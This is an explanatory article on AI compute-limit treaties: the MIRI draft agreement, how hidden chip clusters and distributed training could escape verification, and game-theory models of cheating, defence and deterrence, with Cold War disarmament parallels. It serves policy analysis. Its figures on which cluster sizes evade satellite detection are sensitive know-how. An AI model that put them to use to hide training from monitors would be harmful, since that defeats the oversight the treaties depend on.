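# Whether defensive measures can make AI compute-limit agreements self-enforcing

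## What would a compute limit forbid, and why is a breach hard to see?

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several such ceilings as part of international agreements to slow or halt the development of systems that their makers might fail to control. None is in force. The idea comes from arms control, in which states have capped missiles, warheads and the tonnage of battleships, and have long worried that the other side would sign and then cheat in secret. One response is for each party to defend itself against whatever a cheater might build, so that cheating brings less advantage and an agreement may hold even where inspectors miss violations. Whether this could work for AI depends first on what a limit would forbid and how much of a breach anyone could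 detect.

### Compute, chips and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. In training, a developer runs the network on a large amount of data while a computer gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it.

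Training an AI model takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training run, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. The common yardstick for speed is the H100, a specialised AI chip from the American company Nvidia, which performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Developers link thousands of such chips into a training cluster.

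AI depends on data and algorithms as well as compute, and a treaty-writer would rather limit what a system can do than how much compute is used to train it. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that no one can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance, so compute serves as a stand-in. Compute also has the advantage of being physical. An algorithm can be sent by email, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them.

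### The MIRI draft agreement

A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, sets out a draft treaty article by article. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the dangers are solved, which could take decades.

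The United States and China would lead as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body that runs the daily checks. All other states could join, and they would have a reason to, because members would sell AI chips and chip-making equipment only to one another.

Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, disclose the training code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low compared with the compute already used to train some models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models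 had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is a cautious guess, because nobody knows at what scale danger begins.

The hardware rules are stricter than one might expect from the training rules. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, counts as a covered cluster. Every covered cluster must be in a declared facility open to inspection within 120 days of the treaty's start. Owners keep their property, but governments must file an updated register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and keep counting broken chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the declared site, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

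The cutoff is 16 H100s because an unmonitored cluster of that size would take impractically long to reach the prohibited amount of compute. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold, and two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the prohibition threshold.

The draft also restricts research, though it acknowledges that this is normally a bad idea. Members would ban or supervise work on making the training of general-purpose systems much more efficient, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread a training run over unmonitored sites. To check compliance, they would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring plausible.

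A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and no member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so while the council consists of two states, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both states use their own satellites and intelligence services, forbidding members to conceal anything from those satellites and services, and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

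A state under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Against an established violator, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The paper acknowledges that because the treaty lets AI chips keep existing, a state that broke out might get far before others could stop it. Scrapping the chips and the factories might make a breakout take a decade or more, but it would also end the chips' useful work, so the proposal relies on verification instead.

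### How a breach could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how far verification deserves that trust. It starts from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. This gives the members three tasks. They must prevent uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility. They must detect capacity outside the regime, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared. And they must prevent escape from the regime, so that monitored chips do only permitted work. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a facility can become before the methods stop working. Detection fails first, although the eight proposals they review focus mostly on preventing escape.

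Newly made chips are fairly hard to keep undeclared, because so few firms produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking each chip from fabrication onwards would be enough today, that a secret factory could not make frontier chips, and that in the worst case the agreement's members could halt production. Diverting chips in transit gets easier as a cheater needs fewer of them, but there is no particular number at which tracking stops working.

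Chips already in the world are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company, but the facilities it has catalogued house only 15 percent of the total. It was looking for big sites in public sources, so a determined search would find more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for.

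Governments would look for such chips by combining sales records and informants with satellite images and electricity data. The physical signs quickly become less noticeable as facilities get smaller. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One software classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

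How this affects a treaty depends on the treaty's compute ceiling. The MIRI draft sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, while two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10²⁷. The table extends the 16-chip calculation to larger clusters, assuming the same precision and half-speed operation.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Outward signs if nobody conceals it |
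|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | over 300 years | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Common commercial cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Large cooling plant on a small building, 10 MW load |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Very large site and power draw |

A cheater could exceed the MIRI limit with a container's worth of chips, but would need an enormous facility to exceed the higher limit in a reasonable time. A cheater would probably go well past the limit, though. A run at a hundred times the MIRI limit would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four months, and a cluster that size is close to the edge of what satellites can reveal.

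That edge is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner concealed the site.

A state could also use its declared chips for a forbidden training run and report it as permitted work. The remedy is continuous on-site monitoring with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters on power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs to check that the results match. Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs far more of it than inference does. Scher and colleagues expect that controls built into the chips, strong enough to resist tampering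 by a state, are two to five years away. Their draft also gives inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence sites, to protect state secrets.

All these methods are better at showing that no new model is being trained than at showing that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much through inference alone, but that is much less reassuring now. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Its chief executive described the wait as a first step towards slowing a process in which AI systems help to build their successors. A ceiling on training compute does not directly limit that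 process.

Still, Koopmanschap and Barten consider preventing escape a solvable problem, because inspectors who cannot tell what a cluster is doing can have its power cut. That would work only as long as the host government lets the inspectors stay. A government that expels them is breaking the treaty openly rather than in secret, which is a matter for enforcement.

Training spread over many small sites falls between these cases. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work together on one job, and it forbids owners to split up a cluster to get under the limit. Offenders are hard to find because sixteen H100s fill only two ordinary servers. Fifty rooms with two servers each hold 800 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if the slow links between the rooms didn't delay training. In practice they delay it considerably,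 by an amount that depends on the training method. Satellites can't help find these sites, so the draft bans research into distributed training to keep the technique out of reach. It also relies on whistleblowers and on "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, without a register of every loose chip. These measures may well catch a private group, but if the state itself is cheating, its own officials keep the sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

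Better algorithms offer another way around the limit, because a FLOP ceiling doesn't account for how efficiently a developer uses each operation. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a permitted run can produce what used to require a forbidden one, and the compute needed for a given result has historically fallen roughly threefold each year. The draft counters this with its research ban, its list of approved methods, and a power for the head of the technical body to lower the thresholds immediately, for 30 days. But research lacks the physical signs that make a large data center visible. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services would notice a large secret research effort, but they admit that a small one, pursuing a different approach to AI, might involve only a few people and commonly available hardware. Each efficiency gain also helps anyone hiding chips, because they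 can get the same result with a smaller, less visible cluster.

Even a perfect detector would not settle what response would deter a violation or whether it would come in time. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the discovery of a violation and do not specify either.

### Where the talks stand

Governments are a long way from any such treaty. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which use nearly identical words. The channel was not yet working by mid-November,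 according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state agency reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Under either account, the understanding covers the use of AI and does not restrict training.

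The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) listed safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel as topics for Bessent's own meeting in Shenzhen, and noted that earlier rounds had produced little. None of these reports mentions a ceiling on training compute. Negotiators may have raised one in private, but the public signals conflict. Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays his remark to Fox News that both leaders want regulations. Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to American chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Those rules limit compute in a sense, but China has not agreed to them.

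Even if the two governments signed, each would know that the other might have a cluster that no satellite had found. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders would then weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing themselves. The draft's verification articles affect only the chance of getting caught, not what a successful cheat would gain. Scher and colleagues reject defensive technology as a substitute for a treaty because they expect at least one AI-enabled weapon to be too hard to defend against. Defence that supported a treaty would only have to make cheating not worth the risk. If detection is unreliable, can states reduce the reward for a breach instead?

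## When does an agreement enforce itself, and what can a defence change?

No court or police force could make the United States or China keep a compute limit, so the limit would last only as long as each government preferred keeping it to breaking it. Economists call such an arrangement a self-enforcing agreement. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) writes that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds what it expects to gain by continuing. In a later book chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) explains that the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers a violation. No outsider rules on whether there was a violation or whether it was deliberate.

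This account depends heavily on discovery, because a party that is sure nobody will ever find out loses nothing by cheating. An agreement is weakly self-enforcing if each party keeps it because the other would probably detect a breach and respond. It is strongly self-enforcing if each party would keep it even if nobody would ever detect a breach, because it would gain nothing from one. For example, drivers keep to the agreed side of the road even when no police are around, because they would gain nothing by crossing over. Telser's agreements are weakly self-enforcing, and so is the MIRI draft, which relies on inspectors and sanctions.

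An agreement can also enforce itself yet achieve very little. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties over shared resources improve little on having no treaty when many countries are involved. Part of the reason is that members cannot credibly threaten to stop cooperating forever, because the cheater knows they would soon want to make up. Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate. The number of countries at which cooperation fails depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others. A compute limit that binds mainly two powers at least starts with few parties.

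*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must simultaneously get countries to join, get them to comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Almost every country joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some cuts, and Canada, which had ratified it, was 30 percent over its target in 2005. A compute ceiling far above what any planned training run would use would enforce itself as easily as the climate convention did, but a ceiling that a government wanted to exceed would be harder to enforce.

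### Four payoffs and two dilemmas

Suppose that two states have signed such a limit. Each can comply or break out, meaning that it advances beyond the limit in secret while the other still complies. Write C for a state's payoff when both comply, T when it alone breaks out, R when both race, and S when it alone complies. (Textbooks often use R for the reward of mutual cooperation. Here it stands for the race.)

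In a prisoners' dilemma, T is the highest of the four payoffs, followed by C, R and S. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, because T beats C if the other complies and R beats S if the other races. Both states therefore race and get R, although both would prefer C. Signing a treaty does not help by itself, because it does not change the payoffs.

In a trust dilemma, C is higher than T, while R is still higher than S. A state now wants to comply if the other complies and to race if the other races. Mutual compliance and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. A state has reason to cheat only if it fears that the other is cheating.

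*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It responds to calls for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The case for such a programme assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they are strong reasons not to race. If superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear deterrent, the enemy would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Gaining such a large advantage would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control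 the system. Even if it stayed under control, the few people controlling it could overpower their own country's institutions, and an American victory might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman's example has payoffs of C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table reverses the usual order of the 2 and the 0, but their argument depends on the values given here.) With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will comply. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The better mutual restraint is than a race, the less confident a state needs to be that the other will comply.

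They also show how trust could break down. A government on the verge of building superintelligence thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. It would have held back if it had put the rival's chance below 10 percent.

The argument is weaker for a secret breach of a compute limit. A rival cannot attack a data centre it has not found, so secrecy removes much of the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are easy to observe, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 H100s or more. There is also a wide gap between a ceiling such as 10²⁴ FLOP and superintelligence, so a state might exceed the ceiling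 for a military or commercial advantage, run little risk of losing control, and stop there. For that state, T could easily be higher than C. The two governments may also disagree about the danger, in which case whether the limit holds depends on the less worried one.

It is therefore safer to plan for a prisoners' dilemma. Monitoring strong enough to remove the temptation to cheat would also help two states that only needed reassurance, but reassurance alone would not remove that temptation.

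### How much detection is enough?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, the Texas A&M University economist Gan works out how much monitoring a pause in AI development would need if the parties did face a prisoners' dilemma. The model is a game between a leading country and a follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, the monitoring may reveal it, and the other can then restart its own programme or keep waiting. The game has a single round, and a country that starts cheating cannot stop.

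Gan calculates the payoffs by giving survival a value of 1 and strategic control an additional value of 4. If one country races while the other pauses, it takes all of the control. If both race or both pause, each gets half. The probability of a catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

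| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It alone breaks out (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It alone complies (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These inputs are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the results can show the direction of each quantity's effect but can't predict how long a treaty would last. They also help locate the disagreement with Katzke and Futerman. If a lone breakout carried a catastrophe risk above 34 percent instead of 20 percent, T would fall below C and the same formulas would give a trust dilemma.

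Now let q be the probability that the other country catches a breakout in time. A cheater who is caught ends up in a race and gets R. A cheater who gets away with it receives T. Compliance is at least as good as this gamble if

C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T, which rearranges to q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The monitors could miss two breaches out of three, and a government would still expect to do worse by cheating than by complying. But the threshold concerns only incentives, and at that detection rate a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

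Catching a breakout "in time" means catching it within the response window, the period in which the other party can still respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the probability of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. A 32 percent chance of detection within those 12 months requires an m of about 0.032, which means an average wait of about 31 months for a finding.

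Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R, or 1.5. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m, so the most that either would accept is m = 1.5/27, or about 0.056. With that much monitoring, the chance of detection takes 6.89 months to reach 32 percent. This is the critical window, the shortest response window at which the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is still worth its cost to both parties. If the response window is shorter, some level of monitoring may still deter cheating, but the parties will refuse to pay for it. The response window starts at twelve months, well above 6.89, but it shrinks as computing power grows.

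The critical window reflects only the cost of deterring a breakout. To hold the success rate of an attempted breakout to 10 percent, the same formula gives m = 0.19 over a 12-month window, more than three times what either party would pay.

### Would the other side really restart?

All this depends on the threat that the injured party will resume development. The threat is credible only if R is higher than S, because a country that does better by sitting still after a breach will probably sit still. In Gan's example, restarting wins back half of the control. That half is worth 2, and the probability of survival is 60 percent, so the expected gain is 1.2. Extra development costs reduce the gain by 0.6, and the greater risk to survival in a two-sided race reduces it by another 0.2. The country is still better off by 0.4, so its threat is credible.

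That margin depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. Gan also tests the risks from the scenario used in the rest of the paper, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At the start of a pause under those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. When a race is more dangerous, both sides gain more from avoiding it, but it is harder to believe that either would start one as punishment.

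The threat requires both willingness to resume development and restart capacity, the ability to resume quickly after detecting a breach. Willingness is not enough if the country needs a year to restart its programme. Gan's baseline assumes no restart delay, and each month of delay shortens the response window by a month.

The model also optimistically assumes that findings are always true, that both sides accept them, and that a restart fully restores the contested position. Real inspectors would produce ambiguous evidence and false alarms. Even with sufficient monitoring, racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, because each country will cheat if it expects the other to.

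### Adding defences to the calculation

Gan's game contains no defences. The extension below is this reference's own, and it keeps Gan's numbers except where stated.

In the original game, a successful cheater takes all of the disputed control. Suppose instead that both countries have prepared defences which hold a cheater to a share b, and that the victim keeps the rest. The general name for defences that reduce what a cheater can do to others with the capability it gains is damage limitation. C and R stay the same, and the payoffs to a lone cheater and its victim become

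T = 0.8 × (1 + 4b) − 0.8 = 3.2b

S = 0.8 × (1 + 4(1 − b)) − 0.2 = 0.6 + 3.2(1 − b).

| Cheater's share b | T | S | Detection needed | Critical window | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 0.60 | 32% | 6.9 months | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 0.95 | 3.04 | 0.76 | 26% | 5.5 months | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 0.90 | 2.88 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.1 months | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 0.80 | 2.56 | 1.24 | No level is enough | None | Chicken |
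| 0.70 | 2.24 | 1.40 + 0.16 = 1.56 | None needed | None needed | Compliance always pays |

Modest defences help quite a lot. If they deny the cheater only a tenth of the disputed control, the detection needed falls from 32 to about 20 percent and the critical window from 6.9 to about 4.1 months. The agreement is still only weakly self-enforcing, but it can survive with worse inspectors or less time to react.

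Once b drops below 0.875, S rises above R, which means the victim of a breach is protected well enough to prefer tolerating it to starting a dangerous race. But until b reaches 0.78, T is still above C, so each side still gains by cheating if the other complies. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side would like to race while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. Better detection cannot make the agreement hold in this range, because the cheater expects the victim to discover the breach and do nothing.

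The agreement then needs some other penalty, which can be small because the defences have already removed most of the gain from cheating. At b = 0.8, cheating gains only 0.06 over compliance, and with a 32 percent chance of detection, a penalty of about 0.2 would cancel that gain. Just below b = 0.875, the penalty would have to be about 0.9. It could be, for example, trade sanctions or sabotage of the cheater's project.

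Whatever the penalty, the victim must be willing to impose it. In Barrett's example, the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, where the previous presidential election had been close. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was enough because the EU had an interest in carrying it out. Barrett warns, however, that trade restrictions powerful enough to enforce a climate treaty might not be credible, and the same worry applies to sanctions between the two largest economies.

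Below b = 0.78, T is less than C, so complying is better than cheating even without monitoring, and the agreement becomes strongly self-enforcing. A cheater can keep up to 78 percent of the disputed control and still be worse off than if it had complied, because it has paid for development and doubled the risk of catastrophe. The defences therefore do not have to reduce its share to the equal share it would get in an open race.

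The 78 percent figure falls if control is worth more. With control valued at 8 instead of 4, the defences would have to hold the cheater to 67 percent. But the figure never falls below 56 percent, however valuable control becomes, as long as the catastrophe risks stay the same. It stays above half because a lone breakout is assumed to be riskier than a mutual pause. Deterring a government that believed it could break out safely would take stronger defences.

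The range in which the game is Chicken is more fragile, because it depends on the victim keeping whatever the cheater is denied. Some defences might reduce the cheater's gain without preserving anything for the victim. S would then stay at 0.6, the victim would still want to restart, and the game would change directly from a prisoners' dilemma to a trust dilemma at b = 0.78. The Chicken range also depends on the second racer adding more risk (20 percentage points) than the first (10). If a lone breakout carried a risk of between 25 and 34 percent, a trust dilemma would again replace Chicken. It would therefore be rash to predict that real defences would destroy the threat to restart, but negotiators would have reason to ask whether a well-defended victim would still respond.

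The calculation also leaves out the cost of the defences. This doesn't matter if both countries would build them anyway, because the cost is then the same with or without the treaty. If they build them only because of the treaty, the cost reduces the gain available to pay for monitoring.

### When a defence makes an agreement harder to keep

The defences discussed so far affect only what happens after a lone breakout. Many real defences would also protect people during an open race. This protection is good in itself, but it makes the race a less frightening alternative to the agreement.

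Suppose a defence cuts the catastrophe risk in a two-sided race from 40 to about 23 percent and changes nothing else. R rises from 1.0 to 1.5. A cheater has less to fear from getting caught, so the detection needed rises from 32 to 41 percent. The gain from the agreement also shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0, so both countries will pay for less monitoring. Together, these effects raise the critical window from 6.9 to about 14.3 months. Only 12 months are available at the start, so the countries would not enter the agreement. In this example, the agreement becomes impossible once the risk in a race drops below about 27 percent.

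Whether the world is better off depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the countries were going to race anyway, the defence has reduced the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 23 percent. If they would have kept the agreement, the defence has raised the risk from 10 to 23 percent.

A single defence could easily have both effects. If the defence that holds a cheater to 90 percent of the disputed control also raises R to 1.5, the critical window is about 8.7 months. An agreement is possible at the start, but it is harder to sustain than with no defence. At least the threat to restart becomes more credible, because a safer race is easier to resume.

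The harmful result depends on the defence making only the race safer. If it also reduced the risk during a mutual pause, C would rise and offset some of the loss. Gan considers a measure that helps only when both sides comply, a verified promise that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader. In the example, this cuts the catastrophe risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, raises C to 2.6, and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Safety research carried out under the treaty therefore supports it, but the same protection might not if everyone received it with or without a treaty.

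A defence that gives the leader an edge in an open race may also make the follower more tempted to cheat. Gan finds that the critical window rises to 8.94 months if the leader would win 55 percent of the control in such a race instead of half, and to 11.15 months at 60 percent. In the 55 percent case, cooperation also splits control 55 to 45, so the follower gains less from cooperating but just as much as before from a successful breakout.

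### Paying a rival to hold back

A treaty can make compliance more profitable instead of making a breach less profitable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stay out. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

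In the model, two states do research over many periods. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and any discovery may be transformative AI. That ends the race, with a lasting reward for the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good.

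Under the pact, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting. But the pact may work only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share anything.

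Paying a laggard in cash to hold back can fail where sharing knowledge works, though cash seems simpler. A leader that pays without sharing knowledge keeps pulling further ahead until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and then it stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader expects that and plans to stop paying earlier still, and this reasoning repeats until neither side would keep the deal even at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate, so the leader continues to have a reason to honour the deal.

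Stafford and Trager's result on secret research is perhaps the most useful one for a compute limit. In their model, the laggard can do research that the leader cannot observe, although an accident would reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard cheats and the pact collapses. For others, particularly when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and costly, the laggard does better by abstaining. In some of these cases it would abstain even if it could not be caught, because it gets the leader's discoveries anyway and saves the cost of its own research. A reward can therefore make restraint strongly self-enforcing too, at least in a model.

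The historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final treaty promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the early 1960s. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the bargain and partly to alliances that placed countries under American or Soviet protection. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, as some studies find that countries receiving civilian assistance are more likely to seek weapons because much of the knowledge serves both purposes. Knowledge shared under an AI pact could likewise help a laggard that later decided to break out, a drawback that damage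 limitation does not have.

Defence can also make the leader unwilling to offer the reward. In the Goldilocks example, the loser of the race suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to 1 and change nothing else, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap, because it no longer minds a race enough to reward the laggard for not racing. A defence that protects the loser of a race would reduce the same loss.

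## What happened when defences were proposed as insurance against cheating on arms treaties?

In the 1960s and again in the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators argued over whether defences could insure a disarmament treaty against cheating. The more a treaty cuts arsenals, the more a state gains by hiding a given number of missiles. Suppose two states each have 10,000 nuclear missiles and one of them hides an extra 100. Its surplus is 1 percent, which would hardly matter in a war. If a treaty has cut both arsenals to 1,000, the surplus is 10 percent. At 100 missiles each, the cheater has twice as many as its rival, and at zero it is the only nuclear power.

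A state can insure against cheating by keeping some weapons so that it can retaliate if a cheater attacks. Or it can build defences that stop the cheater's missiles, so that hiding them achieves less. Both measures lower T, the payoff from a lone breakout. But they can conflict, because a defence can also stop missiles fired in retaliation.

### The Gromyko proposal

In 1962 a committee of nations in Geneva was debating two plans for complete disarmament in three stages, one American and one Soviet. The American plan would have cut missiles and bombers by 30 percent in the first stage and eliminated the rest later. The Soviet plan would have destroyed every missile, bomber and submarine that could deliver a nuclear weapon in the first stage. Western delegates asked what would happen if a country hid a few of these weapons.

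In September 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, conceded that the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep a small number of missiles while the rest of the world's weapons were being scrapped. A year later he extended the period to the end of the third stage of disarmament. Delegates called the idea the nuclear umbrella.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, listed the proposal's terms in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1964). Only the United States and the Soviet Union would keep missiles, and only on their own territory. They would have too few to fight a nuclear war, and inspectors would check the missiles at their launch pads. Tsarapkin would not discuss how many missiles each side could keep until the West accepted the principle.

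The umbrella combined both kinds of insurance. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964), each side would keep intercontinental missiles for retaliation, along with anti-aircraft missiles and anti-missile interceptors. Tsarapkin said the interceptors were there in case anyone hid missiles in violation of the treaty. He considered this fear groundless, but his government would accommodate it because it stood in the way of an agreement.

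The British delegate, Sir Paul Mason, thought the interceptors would make matters worse, because the two sides were unlikely to have equally good ones when disarmament began. The side with the better defences could attack, or threaten to, and then shoot down whatever its victim fired back. Interceptors work against legal missiles as well as hidden ones, so defences meant to guard against cheating would also shield a cheater from retaliation. Tsarapkin replied that interceptors were purely defensive, since they destroy missiles only over their owner's territory. He accused Mason of wanting to leave countries open to a surprise attack.

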